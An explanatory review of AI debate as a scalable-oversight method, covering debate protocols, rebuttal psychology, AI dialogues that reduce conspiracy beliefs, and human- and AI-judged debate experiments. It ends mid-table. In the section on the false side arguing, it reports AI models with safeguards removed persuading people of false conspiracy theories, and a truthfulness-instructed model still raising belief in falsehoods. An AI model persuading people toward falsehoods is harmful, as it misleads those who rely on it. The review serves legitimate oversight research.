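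They also showed that, for every problem in PSPACE, the judge need only read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading. Cross-examination stops Alice from changing her story, but it doesn't tell Bob which of her claims to challenge. In the prime-number example, every copy of Alice would consistently deny that its part of the range contained a factor.

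### Protocols for debaters with limited power

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, guarantees that an honest debater can find the error. Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob uses what he has learned about human judgement to predict how a person would rule on each step, and points to one that fails. The judge then asks a person about that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

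The drawback is that Alice can't leave anything out. For a large change to a computer program, she would have to document how and why every part worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This requires an argument that people can check and that is short enough to write, and debaters who can predict how people will judge it. An AI system might find the right answer without being able to produce such an argument.

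Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid writing everything out. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a person can check it. In the prime-number example, if Alice divides the range into ten parts, Bob can say that each has a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't reliably pick a part for which his estimate is badly wrong, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

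When Alice is right, this works in her favour only if she can answer all her smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of changing, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. The protocol will reject some correct arguments because they are too fragile.

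Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) when a claim is split into q smaller ones. With ten smaller claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so each claim has to be split into only a few. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. The paper's original version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

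*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, and the judge will accept the claim if a majority do. If there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false report could change the result, and a random check might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. Bob may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

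When the papers' conclusions also need breaking down, the chances at each level multiply. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob is guaranteed only a 1-in-1,024 chance of catching a false claim in any one debate, so the judge would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing it. With 99 claims at each split, checking everything would mean looking at 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee holds for every question, and honest play is best whatever the opponent does. No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same breakdown.

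Bob's reply in this protocol contains almost no argument. He needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on the papers, but not which one she has misreported. A judge who understood that dependence could make the random choice without him, much as Chen and colleagues suggest. But Alice would still have to speak again afterward, because the judge needs her to defend the chosen paper.

### Perfect play and prompted models

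These theorems show what a format allows when debaters follow the best strategy. A model only instructed to debate may not look for that strategy. It may attack a minor point, repeat its opening or miss a flaw it could have found. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies. They say that even if perfect play is honest, the hope that nearly perfect play will also be honest is "far from a solid argument".

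The theory also requires the judge to rule against a debater who has one point refuted, even if their other points are good, or who abandons a line of argument. Irving and colleagues expect people to find this unnatural. If Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, a human judge may still believe the powerful one.

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a question, so we can't use them to predict whether three rounds will beat one on a particular short story. Like the economic models, though, they give us reason to look for a benefit from replies where the full case won't fit into the openings and the opponent can find a flaw that the judge can check.

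Irving and colleagues proposed testing whether a debate is approaching an answer by asking for the judge's opinion after different speeches. If each new speech near the end still moves the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working, and stopping one speech earlier would have produced the opposite verdict.

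## Rebuttal studies with human audiences

Psychologists have tested how a reply affects ordinary listeners, whereas the theorems describe ideal play in front of a judge who follows a rule. Most of their experiments measure persuasion by having people rate a belief or an intention before and after they hear the arguments. The researchers know which side is right, so they can tell whether people moved towards the truth. But usually only the true side replies, so the researchers can't tell whether the audience would have resisted an equally skilful reply from the false side.

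### Answering a science denier

In 2019, researchers at the University of Erfurt in Germany published six online experiments on whether scientists should answer people who publicly deny scientific findings. The 1,773 participants heard or read an interview with a denier, and most then heard or read an advocate for science reply to the denier. Five experiments were about vaccination against an invented disease, dysomeria, and one was about climate change.

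In one version the denier, Mr Miller, argues that you can't expect anyone to have the vaccine while it is less than 100% safe. The advocate might respond with the vaccine's safety record, which the researchers call a topic rebuttal. Or he might use a technique rebuttal and point out that Miller is demanding the impossible, because nobody can guarantee that any medical product, even aspirin, is completely safe. One group got the topic rebuttal, another got the technique rebuttal, a third got both, and a fourth got no reply.

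The denier did less damage to people's attitudes (g = 0.49) and intentions (g = 0.57) when someone replied, where g is the gap between groups in standard deviations. Replies helped most among the people the denier influenced most, such as those with little confidence in vaccines, and the researchers found no sign that replying backfired. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people less favourable to the scientific advice even when an advocate took part.

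The two kinds of rebuttal worked about equally well. Technique rebuttal reduced the denier's influence by 0.31 on both attitudes and intentions, and topic rebuttal reduced it by 0.21 on attitudes and 0.33 on intentions. These figures are lower than those for receiving any rebuttal at all because about half of each comparison group heard the other kind. Using both kinds had no clear benefit over using one, and in the largest experiment the difference was close to zero.

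A topic rebuttal mainly supports the advocate's own side. The advocate could have written much of it without hearing Miller, although in these experiments it did address the topic he had raised. A technique rebuttal attacks his argument directly. Technique rebuttals did no better than topic rebuttals, which suggests that direct attacks don't persuade audiences more. The researchers also point out that most denial draws on the same five topics and the same five techniques, so advocates could prepare even their direct attacks in advance. However, no group heard an advocate who ignored Miller's argument, so the benefit could come partly from hearing a second speaker at all.

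*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people in total, also found that misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected (d, a similar measure to g, was between 0.75 and 1.06), even though the corrections had large effects (d between 1.14 and 1.33). Corrections worked less well when people had thought of their own reasons for believing the false claim. A misleading opening statement might likewise still affect the judge after the opponent has refuted it.

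### Raising the objection yourself

A speaker can also answer an objection before anyone makes it. Suppose Bob, who recommended Bali in the holiday debate, speaks without having heard Alice. If he says only that Bali is warm, his message is one-sided. If he adds that the traveller will need a passport, it is two-sided. If he also explains that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, researchers call it a refutational two-sided message.

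Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared the three forms across 17 messages. Refutational messages persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that mentioned the other side without answering it. Meta-analyses before and after this experiment found the same order. One of the later ones also found that refutational messages on subjects other than advertising made the speaker more credible. In advertising, refutation made no significant difference, though few researchers had tested it.

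A separate opening can therefore include a rebuttal if Bob guesses what Alice will say, though he wouldn't have to guess after hearing her case. By guessing, he risks raising a problem the judge hadn't considered and failing to deal with it, which would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing.

This advantage is probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to present one side or two. They concluded that the choice matters little on average and that persuaders can't count on it in a particular case. An earlier review of 206 effect sizes found a median correlation of 0.11, which would explain only about 1% of the variation in persuasion. The experiments also measured persuasiveness rather than accuracy, and an advocate for the wrong answer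 can also raise an objection and answer it.

### Answering a believer's own reasons

More recent experiments use AI to answer the reasons each person gives for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received these reasons and argued against the theory for three rounds. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. On a 0 to 100 scale, the dialogues reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chats in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second (d = 1.15 and 0.79). In the first experiment, the reduction was still there two months later.

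Those figures predate a correction. In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses of that data included 2,044 people and still showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

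Comparing a dialogue with an unrelated chat can't separate the effect of replying from the effect of relevant evidence, because the unrelated chat contains neither. Later experiments come closer by comparing a tailored dialogue with untailored material on the same subject.

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their strongest misconception with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given their reasons for believing it. Another group read a textbook-style passage against the myth, similar in length to the dialogues. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied people who held conspiracy theories about two recent events. They recruited 472 people within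 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and 1,042 after the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The untailored material in this study was a list of the known facts.

The table shows how many points lower belief was in each group than among people who had an unrelated chat.

| False belief | Tailored dialogue | Untailored material | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology myth, immediately | 36.6 | 26.8 | 9.8 |
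| Psychology myth, after 10 days | 29.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 |
| Psychology myth, after two months | 20.0 | 11.9 | 8.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Theory about the Trump shooting, immediately | 7.0 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Theory about the Kirk shooting, immediately | 7.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

The textbook passage had about three-quarters of the dialogue's immediate effect, while the lists of facts had very little. One likely reason is that the passage explained the science behind the myth, whereas readers of the lists had to work out how the facts applied to their theory. The value of a tailored reply therefore seems to depend on how good the untailored case is. A debater whose opening already explains why the other answer is wrong may have little to add in a rebuttal.

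These groups differed in more than tailoring. People in the dialogues could also ask questions and object, and Corbett and Tangen's participants found even the unrelated chat more engaging than the textbook. The dialogues about the two shootings also did more to weaken people's belief in their own theories than to raise their trust in the official account. That trust ended up no higher than among people who had read the list, so refuting someone's reasons for one answer doesn't necessarily convince them of the alternative.

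Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of tailoring on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. One version of the AI tailored its information to the person's claim, and the other appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a bare statement that the claim was incorrect, and their effects did not differ significantly.

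### One reply or several

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested how much of the effect came from the back-and-forth. In an experiment with 903 believers, some had the full dialogue and others got a single message that answered the reasons they had written down. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a range of 58% to 101%, so the later replies added between nothing and about two-fifths of the total.

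In another experiment, with 1,290 believers, they changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. When they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8, although the AI still told people that their theory was false. None of the other changes made a detectable difference, including halving the length of the AI's replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, and telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so they don't rule out smaller effects.

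Relevant evidence and argument therefore seem to matter more than the form of the exchange. Similarly, the most useful part of the counter-arguments in the transcript about the alien ship was a new quotation. But a reply can also work by showing that evidence is missing. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution and asked what would support the person's suspicions, and it still reduced belief.

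### When the false side argues too

An AI can also use tailored dialogue to argue for a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, and the sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar shifts in both directions.

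The true side had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, an AI told to use only accurate and truthful arguments raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. Verified quotations similarly limit debaters in hidden-passage tasks, although debaters can still misinterpret what they quote. The AI also still misled people despite the instruction to be truthful, because it raised belief in the theories it argued for, and the researchers' fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

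Corrections also worked well. After the AI with its safeguards removed had argued for a theory, a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This resembles a false opening followed by a true rebuttal, but the correction had two advantages that a debater lacks. The researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the first AI couldn't reply.

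The size of these effects is therefore hard to apply to a judge who hears two equally skilled advocates. A listener who always believes the last speaker would seem to respond perfectly to rebuttals in the Erfurt experiments, because only the advocate for science ever replied. The same listener would be right only half the time in debates where the honest side speaks last half the time.

In a conspiracy dialogue, the AI answers the same person it has to convince, and that person has told it which reasons support the belief. A debater answers the opponent but has to convince the judge. It isn't told which of the opponent's arguments the judge found convincing, so it may use a rebuttal on a point the judge had already dismissed.

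The finding most likely to carry over to AI debate is that one reply with relevant evidence can be nearly as effective as a longer exchange. But both debaters will look for such evidence. A rebuttal round makes verdicts more accurate only if the honest side's replies help the judge more than the dishonest side's replies mislead them, and none of these experiments let both sides reply.

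## Debate experiments with human judges

Most debate experiments let both sides reply, but those with human judges have mostly compared whole debates with consultancy. That comparison can show whether having an opponent helps the judge, but not whether the opponent's replies do. Only one experiment below recorded the same judges' verdicts before and after the rebuttals, and it found no improvement.

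### From isolated arguments to counter-arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) tested opening statements without rebuttals. Experienced freelance writers read short stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look through the story. In some rounds they had only the story, in others the story and quotations, and in others the story, quotations and arguments.

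The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

In one story, a space pilot called Si retires, and the question is what shows his humility. The correct answer is that he doesn't expect to be treated as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The incorrect answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the banquet argues that Si cares little for symbols of prestige, and quotes a line in which he would have preferred something "a bit more tangible". An opponent could have pointed out that wanting a better reward isn't humble. But the writer defending the correct answer discussed only the bar, so the judge had to spot the weakness alone.

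Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because they were independent of each other. Their October 2022 experiment, which included the alien-ship exchange, tested this by adding counter-arguments to the existing openings. They tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best. Each judge gave one verdict after the openings and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. Judges in the quotations-only condition had the same evidence and the same extra time, so comparing the two conditions directly tests what the written rebuttals add.

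Judges could abstain, and the payments initially made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure of an answer. Many judges were overconfident, so Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%. The table gives the percentage of each type of verdict before and after the second round.

| Threshold and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, quotations only | 74.8 → 74.8 | 17.1 → 17.5 | 8.0 → 7.7 |
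| 60%, quotations and arguments | 72.8 → 72.2 | 20.4 → 20.7 | 6.8 → 7.1 |
| 75%, quotations only | 63.3 → 66.7 | 13.7 → 13.7 | 23.0 → 19.6 |
| 75%, quotations and arguments | 60.6 → 64.7 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 26.1 → 22.0 |

With the lower threshold, the counter-arguments made almost no difference. With the higher one, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 points and wrong verdicts didn't rise. But correct verdicts also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw only the new quotations, which leaves 0.7 points for the rebuttals themselves. Excluding abstentions, the arguments, the second round and the change in payments each had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

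With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Parrish and colleagues had chosen these judges for their accuracy after reading the story, so the judges may have needed less help than most people would. Some may also have been reluctant to change a verdict they had already given.

Poor writing doesn't seem to be why the judges did no better with counter-arguments. Raters who had read the stories scored the openings 7.5 out of 10 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones. The counter-arguments scored 7.9 and 7.1, so the honest side's advantage grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points. The raters did notice that some questions, such as those about the mood of a story, were matters of interpretation and that both answers could be defended. A rebuttal has less to expose in those cases.

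### Several rounds with the story hidden

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. After the separate opening statements and after each round of replies, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer. The judge also chose whether to stop or to continue with a small points penalty.

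Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They also stopped debates sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. However, two advocates who never answered each other might have produced some or all of the same gain. The researchers would have needed a double consultancy with human judges to test this.

Consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), but their judges were less accurate, which suggests that the chance to reply matters. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can rely more on a debater's claim if the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't. Glazer and Rubinstein's model includes a similar inference from a missing reply, though nobody tested whether the judges reasoned this way.

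The researchers also classified the causes of each wrong verdict in the debates. In 25% of these cases the judge stopped after one round, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. In 21%, the honest debater didn't respond to the opponent. Because the debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, a judge who stopped after one round saw no replies, and a judge who stopped right after switching gave nobody a chance to answer the argument that caused the switch.

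These figures suggest, but don't prove, that replies would have prevented some mistakes. The percentages are based on only 24 wrong verdicts, six of which came after one round and two after a late switch. The published breakdown also leaves out the 130 correct verdicts. If about 32 of those came after one round too, stopping early was about as common among correct verdicts as among wrong ones.

The judges also decided when to stop. A judge who stopped early may have had a question that looked easy but was misleading, and might have answered it wrong after three rounds too. Randomly assigning judges to one round or several would have removed this problem, but the later rounds would still have added new quotations as well as replies.

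Michael and colleagues ran the same formats with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, as the expert. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies, so adding an opponent did not help. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, the judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. This fits the idea that debate helps only when debaters answer each other. But GPT-4 was also worse at finding evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges were also right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, which left debate less room to improve on consultancy.

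### Better AI debaters

In the human trials that Khan and colleagues published in 2024, copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other. For each speech, one copy wrote 16 drafts and another picked the one most likely to persuade. Twenty-one people judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions about stories they had not seen. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

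As in the earlier study, the ten-point gap reflects everything a second advocate contributes. All the debates had three rounds, so the trials can't show what human judges would have decided after the opening statements alone. The researchers varied the number of rounds only with AI judges.

In half of Khan and colleagues' conditions, judges read a finished transcript. In the other half, they could comment after each round and question the debaters. Accuracy in debate was identical in both cases, which is surprising because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to the points that seem most doubtful.

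The researchers read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the correct answer hadn't responded adequately to the opponent, and in 67% that debater had chosen poor quotations. A verdict could have more than one cause. Many of the poor choices involved missing a quotation that would have disproved something the opponent had said. These mistakes are partly failed rebuttals, but the table lists them as failures to use evidence, so the gap between the two percentages may exaggerate how much more evidence matters than rebuttal.

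The judges thought the later rounds were useful. Of the 16 who answered a survey midway through the project, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. But 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations, so they may have been waiting for more evidence rather than replies. Judges who hadn't decided after the first round may also have already been leaning towards the answer they eventually chose.

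### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges of hidden-passage debates usually have no view at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who did: 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued about each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

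Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from keeping judges who started with the right answer from switching to the wrong one. Depending on their initial confidence, 12% to 20% of them switched after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy. The two formats corrected similar proportions of the judges who started out wrong. A second advocate who never saw the first one's case might prevent as many of these switches, because the judge would at least know that there was evidence on the other side.

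Rahman and colleagues also used two AI models to identify the methods of persuasion in each transcript. Both models found conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates, but found attempts to expose inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. The debaters seem to have spent more effort presenting contrary facts than attacking each other's reasoning. Advocates working in isolation could have found many of those facts.

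Isolated arguments did offer some protection in another experiment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could chat with an AI model before giving a final answer, and they knew the model was right most of the time. Half first read an AI-written argument for each answer.

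People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. The model alone scored 75%. When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than the others (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. It suggests that seeing a case for the other answer can make people less inclined to defer to an expert, even without rebuttals.

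### Three short rounds about science

Carro and colleagues published the most recent experiment with human judges in October 2026. It used questions on which people had weak or mistaken beliefs. For one question, the judges had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech, and neither had a text hidden from the judges to quote from.

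Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with nineteen people switching to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became much more confident.

The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. On final answers alone, it scored about nine points higher, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Before any discussion, their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Across all 324 members of the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably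 helped, but by less than the 16 points in the headline result.

None of the study's five groups stopped after the opening statements. Besides the consultancy group and the three just described, one group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Everyone who read a debate read all three rounds before answering again, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rounds two and three.

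Even a group of judges that stopped after round one would have read some refutation. In the opening speeches about supersonic flight, the debater defending the ban says that Concorde's success contradicts the other statement. The opponent argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Neither debater had seen the other's speech, but both knew which statement the other had to defend.

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the models to start with a particular true or false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if it started with the true belief and less accurate if it started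 with the false one.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, while the human judges didn't. That would also explain why people gained from these debates even though there was no hidden passage. This explanation doesn't show whether the useful information came in the openings or the replies.

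### Why the early experiments found no benefit

The two experiments from 2022 differ from the later ones in several ways.

| Study | What the judge could consult | Debaters | Could the judge ask questions? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | The story, for 90 seconds or five minutes | Freelance writers | No | The same quotations without arguments |
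| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Mostly trained student debaters | Yes | One consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | In half the conditions | One consultant |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments with cited sources | GPT-4o | Yes | One consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | The judge's earlier answer, and one consultant |

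The choice of comparison probably matters most. The control judges in 2022 saw quotations chosen by both sides, so they already had the most useful product of a debate. The later control judges heard only a consultant, who could hide any unfavourable evidence, and this made it much easier for debate to do better.

The debates may have differed less than the headline results suggest. Excluding abstentions, judges who had read the counter-arguments in October 2022 were right in 78% of their verdicts under the lower threshold and 83% under the higher one, compared with 84% for judges in the student debates. This comparison is rough because people who abstain avoid their hardest cases, and because the later researchers chose their questions more strictly. Khan and colleagues, for example, used only questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

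Rebuttals could also contribute less because judges had access to the story. A judge with five minutes could click on a quotation, read the lines around it and see whether a debater had misused it. When the story is hidden, only the opponent can supply those lines.

Debater skill seems to matter too. Under the same rules, debate beat consultancy with student debaters but not with GPT-4. When Khan and colleagues tried weaker models, human judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But skill includes both finding good evidence and answering an opponent, and nobody varied the two separately. Interaction with the judge is a less likely explanation, since judges did just as well reading finished transcripts.

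The later gains don't contradict the null result from 2022, because a good opponent can help a judge who would otherwise depend on one unreliable expert, while written replies add little for a judge who can already check both sides' evidence. None of these researchers measured what a reply adds when the judge has seen both openings but can't check the source, which is the important case for AI debate.

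Testing whether replies help human judges would take a large experiment. If one group read only the openings and the other also read the replies, researchers would need about 900 independent verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. The whole final phase of Khan and colleagues' human trials produced 953 verdicts, divided between debate and consultancy. AI judges can produce that many verdicts far more cheaply.

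## Removing the rebuttals when an AI judges

An AI judge can read the same debate twice, with and without the later rounds, and have no memory of its first verdict. Researchers can therefore compare the two versions on hundreds of questions. In the experiments below, they told the debaters how to argue but didn't train them to win.

### Up to six rounds about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues tried removing the rebuttals in 2024, using GPT-4-Turbo debaters and 400 questions about stories the judge couldn't see. They ran debates of up to six rounds, and AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo remained an accurate judge as the debates grew longer, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

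Khan and colleagues inferred that the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate continues, but another of their results suggests the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo scored the 16 drafts of each speech by how likely they were to persuade the judge. From round to round, the scores rose for the correct side and fell for the incorrect side.

Both results could be right. The scores came from GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the clear drop in accuracy was among weaker judges, which Khan and colleagues thought could not weigh a long exchange. The scores also came from an easier contest. As Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024, the scoring model compared each draft with a dummy argument, while the judge weighed the finished speech against a real opponent's. A correct debater's third speech might do better than its first against a dummy argument and still not help a judge who has also read the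 opponent's reply.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. Judges who questioned a single consultant became more accurate with more rounds, because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judges less deferential. If so, what happens in the extra rounds matters more than their number.

### From three rounds to one

Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one across nine tasks, using 128 questions per task. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

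The debaters wrote simultaneously, so cutting rounds two and three removed every reply. The instructions for round two told debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and those for round three told them to answer the opponent's criticisms. Cutting both rounds had no significant effect on accuracy.

For the hidden stories, Kenton and colleagues suggested that the opening quotations might already settle most questions, so a debater would gain little by exposing the opponent's mistakes. This explanation fits the logic questions less well. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had got wrong, and traced 11 of the wrong decisions to errors in the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the rebuttal.

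One possible reason is that the judges normally gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. But when the researchers asked them to reason first, accuracy either didn't change significantly or fell. The researchers suspected that weaker judges who worked through a problem themselves ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

A smaller experiment also found no benefit from extra turns. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compared two-turn and four-turn debates on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The number of turns made no significant difference to how much a debater gained by telling the truth. Sudhir and colleagues warned that the questions might be too easy to show a difference, because the complexity results predict a benefit from more turns only on harder kinds of problem.

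The main recent evidence on removing rebuttals comes from an experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges in 2026, but all their debates lasted three rounds, so they didn't compare debates with and without rebuttals.

### A critic who has read the answer

Their version of proposer-critic debate has four steps:

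1. The proposer reads a problem and writes an answer.
2. The critic reads the answer, checks it, and declares whether it agrees or disagrees, with reasons.
3. Both write a speech at the same time, having read everything so far. They do this twice, and neither can change sides.
4. The judge reads the problem and the exchange, and decides whether the answer is correct.

Opening-only debate leaves out step 3. In consultancy, only the proposer speaks, and in opening-only consultancy the judge sees only the proposer's answer. The researchers used the same answers across formats in almost every comparison, so differences in the verdicts should come from what the judge read after the answers.

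The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. In each pairing, the proposer and critic were the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

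| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% |

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), gives the judges' macro-F1 in all four formats. The last column below shows how often the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals.

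| Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and critique (opening-only debate) | Full debate | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 96.3% |
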